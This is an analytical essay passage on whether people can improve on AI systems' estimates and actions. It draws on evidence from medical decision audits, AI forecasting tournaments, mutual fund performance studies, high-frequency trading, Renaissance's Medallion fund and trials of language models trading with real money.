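Medicine offers a cleaner test of whether people have information that an algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) describes a method that pairs patients with identical or nearly identical recorded data and checks whether a doctor's predictions still distinguish between them. Suppose a doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home in each of 20 pairs, and only one patient in each pair turned out to need hospital care. A doctor who knew nothing beyond the chart would be right about 10 times, and would have only a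 0.6% chance of being right 16 times or more.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions reflected information that a standard screening tool didn't have, although the tool was arguably more accurate overall. The doctors must have had extra information, because nobody can distinguish two identical charts by reading them more skilfully. They may have noticed how a patient looked or what the patient said. A future system with a camera and a microphone might observe the same things.

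People can have useful information that an AI lacks and still fail to combine it well with the AI's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history, which the AI didn't have, improved the diagnoses, but the predictions didn't reliably improve them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading, though both were often based on the same signs in the image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it was usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

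### AI forecasters catch up with people

Forecasting tournaments are closer to a test of skill, because most of the relevant information is public. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the main comparisons. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are about data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In the first results (ForecastBench, 2025), superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.096, members of the public 0.121, and the best language model 0.122.

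By July 2026, the gap had more or less closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on the market questions, which depend more on judgement about unusual events. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models.

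The institute hasn't collected new forecasts from superforecasters since 2024, so it estimates how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people's past performance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

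Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids this problem by having professionals and bots forecast the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of top bots against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
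|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the professionals could still be somewhat better or worse than the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so averaging in many weak forecasters made the team's forecasts worse overall.

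These are live tournaments, in which nobody knows the answers yet. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, casts doubt on earlier claims that language models had matched superforecasters, because those claims relied on questions whose answers were already known. Information about the outcome can leak into such tests through a model's training or its search results.

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, in Texas, built the winning bot with less than 150 hours of work and for a couple of thousand dollars. However, the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions only cover events up to about four months ahead.

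Much of the bots' progress seems to come from gathering public information faster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The author still thinks people have better judgement, because they know from experience how things tend to go, but adds that human forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time for analysis that would take them a week and a machine half an hour.

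### What market prices add

An AI system that is as accurate as people can still be inefficient relative to them, because averaging its forecasts with theirs may beat both. The 2025 report on AIA Forecaster, which the fund manager Bridgewater built, found that the system was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The result doesn't show whether the market contributed information or skill, because a price combines traders' private facts with their judgement.

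ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price with each market question, so readers can check whether the forecasts add anything to the price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, an early warning that models might add little to them.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. After correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, but forecasters saw a price that was ten days older and less accurate, so Dominus is too harsh in describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than they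 would have by copying the older price.

The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Their uncorrected p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers these fair to use because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That reason is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it had done well on much of the same data, so the system's p-value probably overstates the evidence.

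ForecastBench also tests some basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models have fewer tools than the tournament entries, so the price probably gave them recent information they lacked. They lost some of the benefit by giving forecasts that differed from the price, which is a failure of skill.

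A few developers claim to beat market prices with real money. Hindustan Times reported that the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, another prediction market, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. FutureSearch's record is short. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, but with so many people betting, some of the best returns will be due to luck.

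### Questions that tournaments do not cover

People may keep an advantage on questions unlike those in tournaments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, accepts that AI systems match or beat top people on ordinary questions, but lists several kinds where their ability is unproven, including conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these. In November, experts there still thought the systems were behind the best superforecasters, though a proper benchmark was months away. Since people and AI systems can read the same news, any human advantage here would come mainly from skill.

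Causal questions are harder to score. If a party wins an election because the economy is bad, and the economy stays bad, a forecast that the economy will be bad if that party wins can be right without showing that the party did any harm. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

Long-range forecasts are difficult to check because the results can take decades to arrive. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still helps when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

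People and machines seem to share a bias when they forecast AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. If the pattern is real, an observer with no private information can improve these forecasts by raising them, so the forecasts fail even the weak form of the hypothesis. But forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together, and some experts treat the whole period from 2022 to 2026 as a single large miss. One miss is weak evidence of which way the next forecast will be wrong.

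## What the results of professional fund managers show

Most professional fund managers do worse than the stock market. This is weaker evidence than it seems that skilled people would also fail to improve on a very capable agent's estimates. Managers can trail the market for reasons other than a lack of skill, and several of those reasons don't apply when a person judges an AI's estimate.

### The record since 1933

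In 1933, the economist Alfred Cowles concluded that the best records of stock market forecasters were probably due to chance, as Ganti recounts in *Measuring the Managers* (2026). Cowles had no precise theory of how much a risky portfolio should earn. The capital asset pricing model of the 1960s supplied one, in which the required return on a share depends on how strongly the share moves with the whole market. In 1968, Michael Jensen applied this model to 115 mutual funds, which invest the pooled money of many savers. After expenses, the funds earned about 1.1 percentage points a year less than the model required for their risk.

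Mark Carhart showed in 1997 that when funds seemed to win year after year, it was mostly because they happened to own shares with momentum and because some funds had lower costs than others. The persistence he couldn't explain this way was mainly among the worst funds, which kept doing badly.

S&P, which earns money from funds that follow its indexes, regularly compares active funds (those whose managers choose what to buy) with an index. Its latest figures are from *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) and *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty), and its twenty-year figure is from *Active Management's Persistent Failure* (Swedroe). Morningstar (2026) also publishes regular comparisons, but it compares active funds with actual index funds, which have costs of their own. The longer-term Morningstar figures here are from *Active funds gained ground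 in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (InvestmentNews, 2026).

| Funds | Period | Closed or trailed |
|---|---|---|
| S&P, large American companies | First half of 2026 | 67% |
| S&P, large American companies | 2025 | 79% |
| S&P, large American companies | Ten years to 2025 | 86% |
| S&P, all American share funds | Twenty years to 2025 | 95% |
| Morningstar, American share funds | Year to June 2026 | 64% |
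| Morningstar, all categories | Ten years to June 2026 | 75% |
| Morningstar, large fast-growing American companies | Ten years to June 2026 | 95% |

Both companies count a fund that closed or merged as a failure. Leaving such funds out would make the managers look better than they were, because bad funds close more often. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, reports that 23% of the worst quarter of American share funds closed or merged within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best quarter. The rule is a little harsh, since a fund can also merge while it is ahead, but most of the funds that survived also trailed the index. Swedroe reports that 47.3% of American share funds survived the twenty years. Only 5% both survived and beat the index, so about 89% of the survivors trailed it.

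S&P's headline figures also give a tiny fund the same weight as a huge one. LeCompte's *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* summarises a draft in which Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley object to this and weight funds by the dollars invested in them instead. Over the same twenty years, the average American share fund trailed by 2.59 percentage points a year, but the average dollar in such funds trailed by 1.47.

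Most funds can trail an index even if managers match it on average. Suppose nine of the ten shares in an index gain 5% and the tenth gains 55%. The index gains 10%. A manager who picks one share at random has the same expected return as the index but a 90% chance of trailing it. Real funds hold many shares, but a few very large winners can have a similar effect on them.

### Why the average manager has to trail

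William Sharpe argued in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that active investors earn less on average than passive investors after costs. A passive investor holds every share in proportion to its market value, and everyone else is active. Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and return 10%, or $10 billion. Passive investors own $40 billion of them and earn $4 billion. The remaining $6 billion goes to active investors, who own $60 billion, so they also earn 10%. If active investing costs 1% a year and passive investing 0.1%, active investors end up with 9% on average and passive investors with 9.9%.

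Before costs, the average active investor earns the market return, no matter how wrong prices are. If the market returns 10% and half the active money earns 14% by exploiting mispricings, the other half must earn 6%. If every manager became twice as skilled, their average before costs would still be 10%. The average active investor's shortfall after costs is therefore no evidence that prices are efficient.

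*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) found that American stock funds don't beat the market as a group. Their combined holdings are close to the whole market, and their investors trail the market by roughly the funds' costs. The funds could have done better, since they manage only part of the actively invested money and other investors could have lost to them.

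Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that passive investors also have to trade, because the market changes. Suppose active investors buy a new company's shares at $20 and sell them to index funds at $21 when the company joins the index. The active investors gain $1 a share at the expense of the index funds, so the two groups no longer earn the same return before costs. Active managers could therefore outperform passive investors before costs, but not necessarily by enough to cover those costs.

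S&P also calculates returns before fees. By that measure, 78% of large-company funds and 56% of small-company funds still trailed their benchmarks over ten years. Ganti and colleagues rightly conclude that fees alone can't explain the record. But S&P adds back only each fund's published expenses, so the returns still reflect the costs of buying and selling shares and the effect of a few large winners. The before-fee figures also cover only 605 of the 937 large-company funds in the after-fee figures.

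### Separating luck from skill

An average can hide a few excellent managers, but returns are too noisy to reveal a small advantage quickly. If chance typically moves a fund's return five percentage points above or below its benchmark in a year, a manager with a true advantage of one point a year would need 100 years for their average excess return to be two standard errors above zero. Of 3,000 managers with no advantage, about 70 would pass the same test by luck.

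Fama and French therefore asked what the whole range of records would look like if luck were the only difference between funds:

1. They estimated each fund's alpha, which is its average abnormal return, using a model that allows for the market, company size and the value effect. They divided it by its standard error to get a t-statistic, so that a long, steady record counts for more than a short, erratic one.
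2. They subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns. The adjusted returns go up and down as before, but their true alpha is zero.
3. They drew months at random, with repeats, to make up an artificial history. Every fund got the same months, so funds that rise and fall together still did so.
4. They recalculated the t-statistics, repeated the process many times and compared the results with the real ones.

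If the best real records are better than the best records simulated from luck alone, some managers must have skill. In one comparison that Cochrane highlights in his teaching notes, luck alone would put 5% of funds above 1.88 and 5% below −1.86. The real cut-offs were 1.51 and −2.85, so there were fewer good records and more bad ones than luck would produce.

In the simulation of returns after costs, a true alpha of zero means that a manager has just enough skill to cover the costs, and few managers had more than that. According to CFA Institute (2011), a portfolio of the top 3% of past winners would do about as well as low-cost index funds, and the other active funds would do worse. But when Fama and French added the funds' published expenses back to their returns, the best and worst results were both more extreme than luck would produce, so some managers were good at choosing shares and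 some were bad at it.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) shows that the method can miss skill even when some funds have large true alphas. A simulated history may include very few of a short-lived fund's months, which produces extreme results and exaggerates the effect of luck. The paper also shows that a rival method finds skill too often, even when no fund has any. The choice of method also affects results in Britain, where Blake, Caulfield and colleagues found that 95% of managers failed to beat luck before fees under one method and that all of them failed under another.

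Repeated success is another possible sign of skill, but S&P's figures on it are mixed. Among funds in large American companies that were in the top half in 2021, 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected from chance. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence of luck. But 49% of the top half of 2023 stayed there in each of the next two years, about twice the 25% expected from chance, which by the same reasoning would be evidence of skill. Both results are better explained by funds with similar styles doing well or badly at the same time. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter over the three years to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter over the next three, which is unlikely to be due to a sudden improvement in their managers' skill.

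### When money follows skill

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed a model in 2004 in which managers are skilled and investors still earn nothing extra. They assumed that a manager's advantage shrinks as the fund grows, because good ideas run out and large trades move prices. Investors keep adding money to a fund until they no longer expect it to beat an index fund after fees.

Suppose each extra $100 million lowers a manager's advantage over the index by one percentage point, and every fund charges 1%.

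| | Star manager | Lesser manager |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage on the first dollar | 4% | 2% |
| Size at which investors stop adding money | $300 million | $100 million |
| Advantage before fees at that size | 1% | 1% |
| Advantage after fees | 0% | 0% |
| Fees per year | $3 million | $1 million |

The star manager is much better, but the two funds have the same returns and differ only in their size and in what the managers earn. Success doesn't persist in this model either. After a good year, investors think more highly of a manager and put more money into the fund, which brings its advantage after fees back to zero. Some managers avoid this by refusing outside money, as Renaissance's Medallion fund does.

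Berk and Jules van Binsbergen therefore measured skill in dollars in a 2015 paper. They compared each fund's return before fees with that of index funds investors could have bought at the time, then multiplied the difference by the fund's size. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted up to ten years. This result is hard to reconcile with Fama and French's finding that funds as a group roughly match the market before costs. Estimates of skill, like any measure of abnormal returns, depend on the benchmark.

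The evidence for Berk and Green's model is mixed. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* that 75% of funds had an alpha of zero after expenses, as the model predicts. But fund returns are so noisy that a slightly skilled or slightly unskilled manager can easily end up in this group. The model can't explain why the average dollar trails by more than a percentage point a year, since it implies that investors would have left the losing funds. Morningstar also found that in 16 of 20 categories, choosing among the cheapest fifth of funds improved the chance of picking a winner. Fees are published, so they wouldn't help anyone choose if investors moved their money as the model assumes.

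It is hard to predict which managers will beat the market after fees, though avoiding expensive ones helps. Investors' poor results don't show that managers lack skill, because competition and fees can use up the benefit of skill before it reaches investors.

### Rivals and agents

Fund managers compete mainly with one another, so the price each is trying to beat already reflects the others' research. Swedroe says that about 20% of active funds had a statistically significant alpha when the investment consultant Charles Ellis studied them, and that fewer than 2% do now. He attributes the fall partly to tougher competition, because there are more professionals and fewer badly informed investors to profit from. Barras and colleagues likewise found that a significant proportion of funds were skilled before 1996 but almost none were by 2006. A manager today may know more than a predecessor did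 and still get worse results.

A person who judges a single agent's estimates doesn't have to beat such rivals. Suppose an agent's estimates for a certain kind of house repair are $5,000 too low on average, and 1,000 builders have noticed. Each builder can get a better estimate by adding $5,000, without making the others' corrections less useful or having to earn back a fee. Sharpe's arithmetic doesn't apply either, since all 1,000 builders can be more accurate than the agent at once.

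For this reason, a person may be able to improve on an agent that is at least as accurate as a market that professionals fail to beat. The agent may be more accurate than any market, or may have learned what the builders know from their invoices, but fund returns are not evidence of either. If the agent is efficient relative to the builders, they will by definition fail to improve on it, however fund managers have performed.

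The problem of telling skill from luck carries over from fund managers to people who try to predict a superhuman agent's errors. If 1,000 people guess at random whether each of ten of the agent's estimates is too high or too low, about eleven of them will be right at least nine times. They should have to repeat that success on new estimates before anyone credits them with skill. A short test can also miss a real advantage. Someone who is right 55% of the time needs about 400 guesses to stand two standard errors above chance, so a few dozen failed attempts to correct an agent would not show that it is efficient.

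## What machine traders show

It can take decades to tell a fund manager's skill from luck, but luck can't explain the records of some firms that trade by computer. These firms are the closest example of machines outperforming people in a market. Some react faster than anyone else to public news, and others find statistical patterns that people miss. Neither ability is general reasoning. Language models come closer to it, but their trading record so far is much weaker.

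### A race to trade on public news

Stock exchanges let traders post standing offers that anyone can accept. High-frequency traders, whose computers place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second, race to accept offers that have just gone out of date. A typical race goes like this:

1. A trader offers to sell shares in a London company at £10.00.
2. The price of share futures jumps in Chicago. Anyone with a data feed can now work out that the London shares are worth about £10.02.
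3. Several firms' computers send orders to buy at £10.00, while the seller's computer sends a message to cancel the offer.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message comes first, that firm gains 2 pence a share, and the exchange rejects the others as too late.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. None of the competing firms has private information or a better analysis. Even if they all had identical equipment, the exchange would still process one message first, so competition doesn't remove the profit.

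Ordinary trading records don't show the races because they leave out the losers' messages. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used every message that the London Stock Exchange received or sent about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including the rejections. For the 100 largest companies, they found an average of 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. About 22% of trading in these companies' shares took place in races, though the average race was worth only about £2. In one race out of five, the winner's trade was losing money a second later.

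Traders who post standing offers bear the losses, and they charge everyone else slightly more to make up for them. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about half a basis point (0.005%), or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They estimate that it comes to about $5 billion a year for shares worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion), but they extrapolated from nine weeks of British data. An exchange could end the races by collecting orders for a moment and processing them together in an auction. Arriving a few microseconds earlier would then give no advantage, so firms would have to compete on price.

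### Why the fastest firms keep winning

In the London data, six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), Baron, Brogaard and colleagues found similar concentration among 16 high-frequency firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares between 2010 and 2014. The five fastest firms, and above all the single fastest, earned much more than the rest. Earnings depended on a firm's speed rank rather than its absolute speed. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, the firms that moved up the ranking earned more.

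The fastest firms got to more of the worthwhile trades first, but they were no better at judging which trades were worthwhile and did not earn more per krona traded. Profits stayed concentrated over the five years, although new firms entered and everyone got faster. Newcomers tended to be slower and earn less, and they often left. New competitors mostly raised the speed needed to profit from a pricing error, whereas in most markets they shrink the profit itself.

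*Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), an earlier study of American share futures, put the typical high-frequency firm's Sharpe ratio at 4.3. At that ratio, a firm's average return is two standard errors above zero after about 11 weeks, while a good fund manager might need a century to reach the same threshold.

During a race, anyone who sees the Chicago price could tell whether the London price is too high or too low, but the London price is corrected before a person can read both. People could have the same problem with an AI system that updates its estimates every second. They might know that its last estimate was out of date but never get a chance to use that knowledge.

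### Medallion and the value of a tiny edge

Renaissance Technologies uses computers to find patterns in past prices and other data. Its Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, examined these returns in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that he had "never seen anything like it".

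Risk doesn't explain the record, because Medallion tended to do slightly better when the market fell. Luck doesn't explain it either. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that the annual returns had a standard deviation of 31.7%, which puts the 31-year average more than 11 standard errors above zero. Medallion never lost money over a full year before fees, although BloombergQuint's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* reports 24 losing months between 1990 and 2000. The figures come from Gregory Zuckerman's book about Simons, and the fund's methods remain secret.

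Individual trades were far less impressive. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, said Renaissance was right 50.75% of the time, in a remark that Aquilina and colleagues quote from the same book. A firm making even-money bets of $1 with that accuracy would gain an average of 1.5 cents per bet. Over 17,800 independent bets, it would expect to gain $267, with luck typically moving the total by $133 either way, and it would lose money overall only about 2% of the time. Real trades aren't equal in size or independent, and Medallion also enlarges its bets with borrowed money, but a small edge can still produce a fairly reliable profit over many trades.

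Even Renaissance, then, can barely predict any single price. A fund can make billions from an edge that small by betting on it all day, but an equally small bias in an AI system's estimates hardly matters to someone who wants one answer.

People are much easier to predict than prices. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) found that a machine could predict the direction of 71% of fund managers' trades from their past behaviour. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the accuracy of price predictions, because some directions may be more common than others. But managers should be easier to predict, because traders compete to remove patterns from prices and nobody has the same incentive to remove them from a manager's habits.

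### Why Medallion stays small

At Medallion's average growth rate before fees, $100 invested in 1988 would have become $398.7 million by the end of 2018. Nobody could have earned that return on a large sum, because $10 million would have become about $40 trillion, more than all American shares were worth at the time. As in Berk and Green's model, the fund's advantage would shrink if the fund grew.

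Renaissance therefore keeps Medallion closed to outsiders and runs it for its employees. It also appears to pay out much of the profit each year to keep the fund's size steady, according to *Renaissance*, on the investment blog The 7 Circles. Even so, The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* put the fund's profits since 1988 at $100 billion.

Renaissance's funds for outside investors are bigger than Medallion and have done less well. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that in 2016, a slow year for Medallion, the fund returned 25% after fees, while two of the other funds returned 21.5% and 10.7%. The market can therefore be inefficient for Medallion's first few billion dollars and much closer to efficient for the next hundred billion, even when the same firm chooses the trades.

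### What trading firms earn now

The largest computerised trading firms now earn far more than the total estimated value of speed races in share trading. Jane Street earned a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, according to *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (VCCircle, 2026). It took in another $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Jane Street Records Staggering Q1 Trading Haul* (Finance News Network). Hudson River Trading took in a record $11.4 billion in the second quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney (2026).

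Some of this revenue comes from prediction. Jane Street did especially well from positions it held for several minutes to several days, which is far too long for speed to explain the gains. But revenue is a poor measure of how wrong prices are. These firms are also market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell and charge a small margin, as a currency exchange does. Jane Street's first-quarter revenue also included large gains on its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. And firms can earn more by competing less, as learning programs did in simulations by Dou and colleagues.

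### A machine analyst with 170 public facts

Trading firms don't publish their methods, so researchers have built machine traders of their own to see what public information is worth. Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues created an "AI analyst" to improve the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds between 1990 and 2020, as Walsh (2025) describes in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*. It worked as follows:

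1. The program learned from past data how 170 public variables, such as company size, credit ratings and the tone of earnings calls, related to later returns.
2. Each quarter, it sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance.
3. It replaced some of a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares that looked better, keeping the fund's general level of risk and number of shares. It moved money from the worst holdings into an index fund.
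4. At the end of the quarter, it went back to the fund's real holdings and started again.

The results come in two versions. The second is from a talk at Singapore Management University, *The Trading Value of Public Information*, which appears to describe a revision of the same study.

| | Walsh's account | The later talk |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' abnormal profit per fund per quarter | $2.8 million | $2.6 million |
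| Extra profit from the program | $17.1 million | $12.7 million |
| Managers whom the program outperformed | 93% | 90% |

The program may have benefited from hindsight, though it did not see future returns directly. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) explains that the researchers retrained it every year on the data available up to then. But they chose its method and its 170 variables decades later. The program is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Leo Breiman published the standard version of that method only in 2001, so a manager in 1990 could have looked up the same facts but could not have analysed them the same way.

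Trading costs are another concern, because the program changed roughly half of the holdings every quarter. For a $1 billion fund, that means selling $500 million of shares and buying $500 million of others, so each 0.1% in trading costs the fund $1 million. The program relied heavily on company size and trading volume, which suggests that some of the gains came from small, thinly traded shares that are expensive to trade. According to the talk, the program preserved each fund's costs as well as its style and risk. The later estimate is one-quarter lower but still large, so costs alone probably don't explain the result.

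The estimated gains also assume that only one fund uses the program. DeHaan's co-author Suzie Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. The advantage may already have shrunk. Systematically Biased's *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* shows that profits from patterns found by searching accounting and market data fell from around 2004, so an average over 1990 to 2020 probably overstates what the program would gain today.

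DeHaan interprets the profits as a measure of the cost of processing public information. The data were free, but a fund would have needed many more analysts to use them fully. This agrees with Grossman and Stiglitz's model, in which prices leave just enough profit to pay for research. DeHaan's interpretation also implies that share prices in 1990 could have been efficient relative to the people trading then but inefficient relative to someone with the same data and a 2020s computer.

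### When a model remembers the answers

Hindsight is a much bigger problem for language models. DeHaan's program used only the numbers the researchers gave it, but a language model's training data includes accounts of what happened later. For example, a model trained on text up to 2024 can use information about the pandemic when deciding whether to buy airline shares in January 2020.

Even a small leak can ruin a test. Suppose a model has no skill but remembers the right answer for 2% of its trades and guesses the rest. It will be right 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 51% of the time, which is higher than Mercer's figure for Renaissance.

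In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that language models could recall exact past values of economic statistics and share indexes. Instructing the models to ignore everything after a given date did not stop them from using what they had memorized. Hiding company names didn't reliably prevent this either, because the models were good at identifying the company from the rest of the text.

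A safer test uses only events after the model's training data end. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked models whether each new headline was good or bad for a company's share price. They then simulated buying shares on good news and selling them short on bad news. The strategy earned about 34 basis points a day before trading costs, which adds up to more than 80% a year.

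Trading costs could consume most of that. A strategy that holds $1 of shares, sells another $1 short and replaces everything daily makes four $1 trades a day. If the 34 basis points are measured on $1, the profit is gone once each trade costs 8.5 basis points. The predictions also worked best for small companies and bad news, where trading is expensive and selling short can be difficult. The returns fell as more people used language models, much as returns on other anomalies did after publication.

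### Language models with real money

Live trading removes hindsight. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency futures between 18 October and 3 November 2025. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost between 31% and 63%.

The average model lost about 28%. The winner's gain is not evidence of skill, because the best of six unskilled traders whose results had the same average and spread would typically gain about 16%. Luck mattered even more because the contest lasted just over two weeks and the models could borrow to enlarge their bets.

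*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), a broader trial, followed 21 language models for 50 trading days as they managed portfolios of American shares and Polymarket contracts at live prices. Models that ranked higher on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, did not necessarily trade better. But the trial was still so short that a model would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to stand two standard errors above zero, slightly higher than the ratio of the typical high-frequency firm in American futures. The trial could therefore have missed any realistic amount of skill.

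Both trials used models from 2025, and newer ones may trade better. AI systems have caught up with strong human forecasters in contests, but a trader also has to beat the market price by enough to cover trading costs.

### Efficient for most people but not for a few firms

A saver, a fund manager and Renaissance all see the same prices. The saver should treat those prices as efficient, and most fund managers probably should too, but Renaissance has good reason not to. Someone who judged the market in 1988 by the record of ordinary mutual funds would have concluded that nobody could earn 66% a year by trading, but Renaissance went on to do it.

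Tests of an AI system can mislead in the same way. If 1,000 experts fail to improve on its estimates, a small group with better tools may still succeed. That group may be hard to find, because people who profit from an error have a reason to keep it secret, as Renaissance does.

### The people behind the machines

These firms rely on people to choose the data, look for mistakes in the programs and decide what to try next, so none of them is a single machine that beats the market alone. Medallion's staff includes dozens of people with PhDs. The high-frequency trading firm Virtu said in its third-quarter results for 2026 that it was hiring and investing in its research teams (Benzinga, *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

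People can also improve the predictions themselves. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built an AI analyst whose share price forecasts beat those of most human analysts. The machine did best when there was a lot of clear information, while people did better when a forecast depended on knowledge of a particular industry or company. Combining the machine's forecasts with the analysts' worked best, so the machine was not efficient relative to the analysts it beat.

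The firms' success is therefore weak evidence about a single general agent. A trading program only needs to predict a company's share price over the next few seconds or days, which it can do without understanding the company. It can make and check millions of these predictions a year. An agent that estimates the effects of a new drug policy may wait ten years to find out whether it was right.

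## From efficient prices to efficient actions

An agent can predict well and still choose badly. Suppose a navigation program perfectly estimates the travel time of every route it considers, but never considers the ferry. A passenger who knows about the ferry can't improve those estimates, but can find a faster route. To be instrumentally efficient, an agent has to think of every useful plan that people can think of, work out what each would do, and act on the best one. Markets provide evidence only about estimates, so the claim that an agent's actions are efficient needs separate support.

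### Plan X and plan Y

Arbital makes the argument with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody argues that the AI will follow plan X, which yields 1 million paperclips. A listener thinks for five minutes and comes up with plan Y, which seems to yield 1.5 million. If the AI is efficient relative to the listener, at least one of these is true:

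1. The AI will not choose X.
2. Y has a flaw that the listener missed.
3. X is better than it looks.

If Y really would yield 1.5 million paperclips, the listener can expect the AI's own plan to yield at least that many on average. The listener can't conclude that the AI will choose Y, because the AI may know of a plan Z that yields 10 million.

The argument is stronger the less often the agent errs. Suppose X and Y are the only options, the listener is 80% sure that Y is better, and the AI chooses X. If the AI picks the worse option 1% of the time, the probability that Y was better falls to (0.8 × 0.01)/(0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99), or about 4%. If it picks the worse option 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 50%. Anyone who says that an AI "wouldn't do X" is therefore assuming that it is very reliable on such questions.

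The listener also has to know the AI's goals. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that good predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, while two equally skilled generals may want opposite outcomes.

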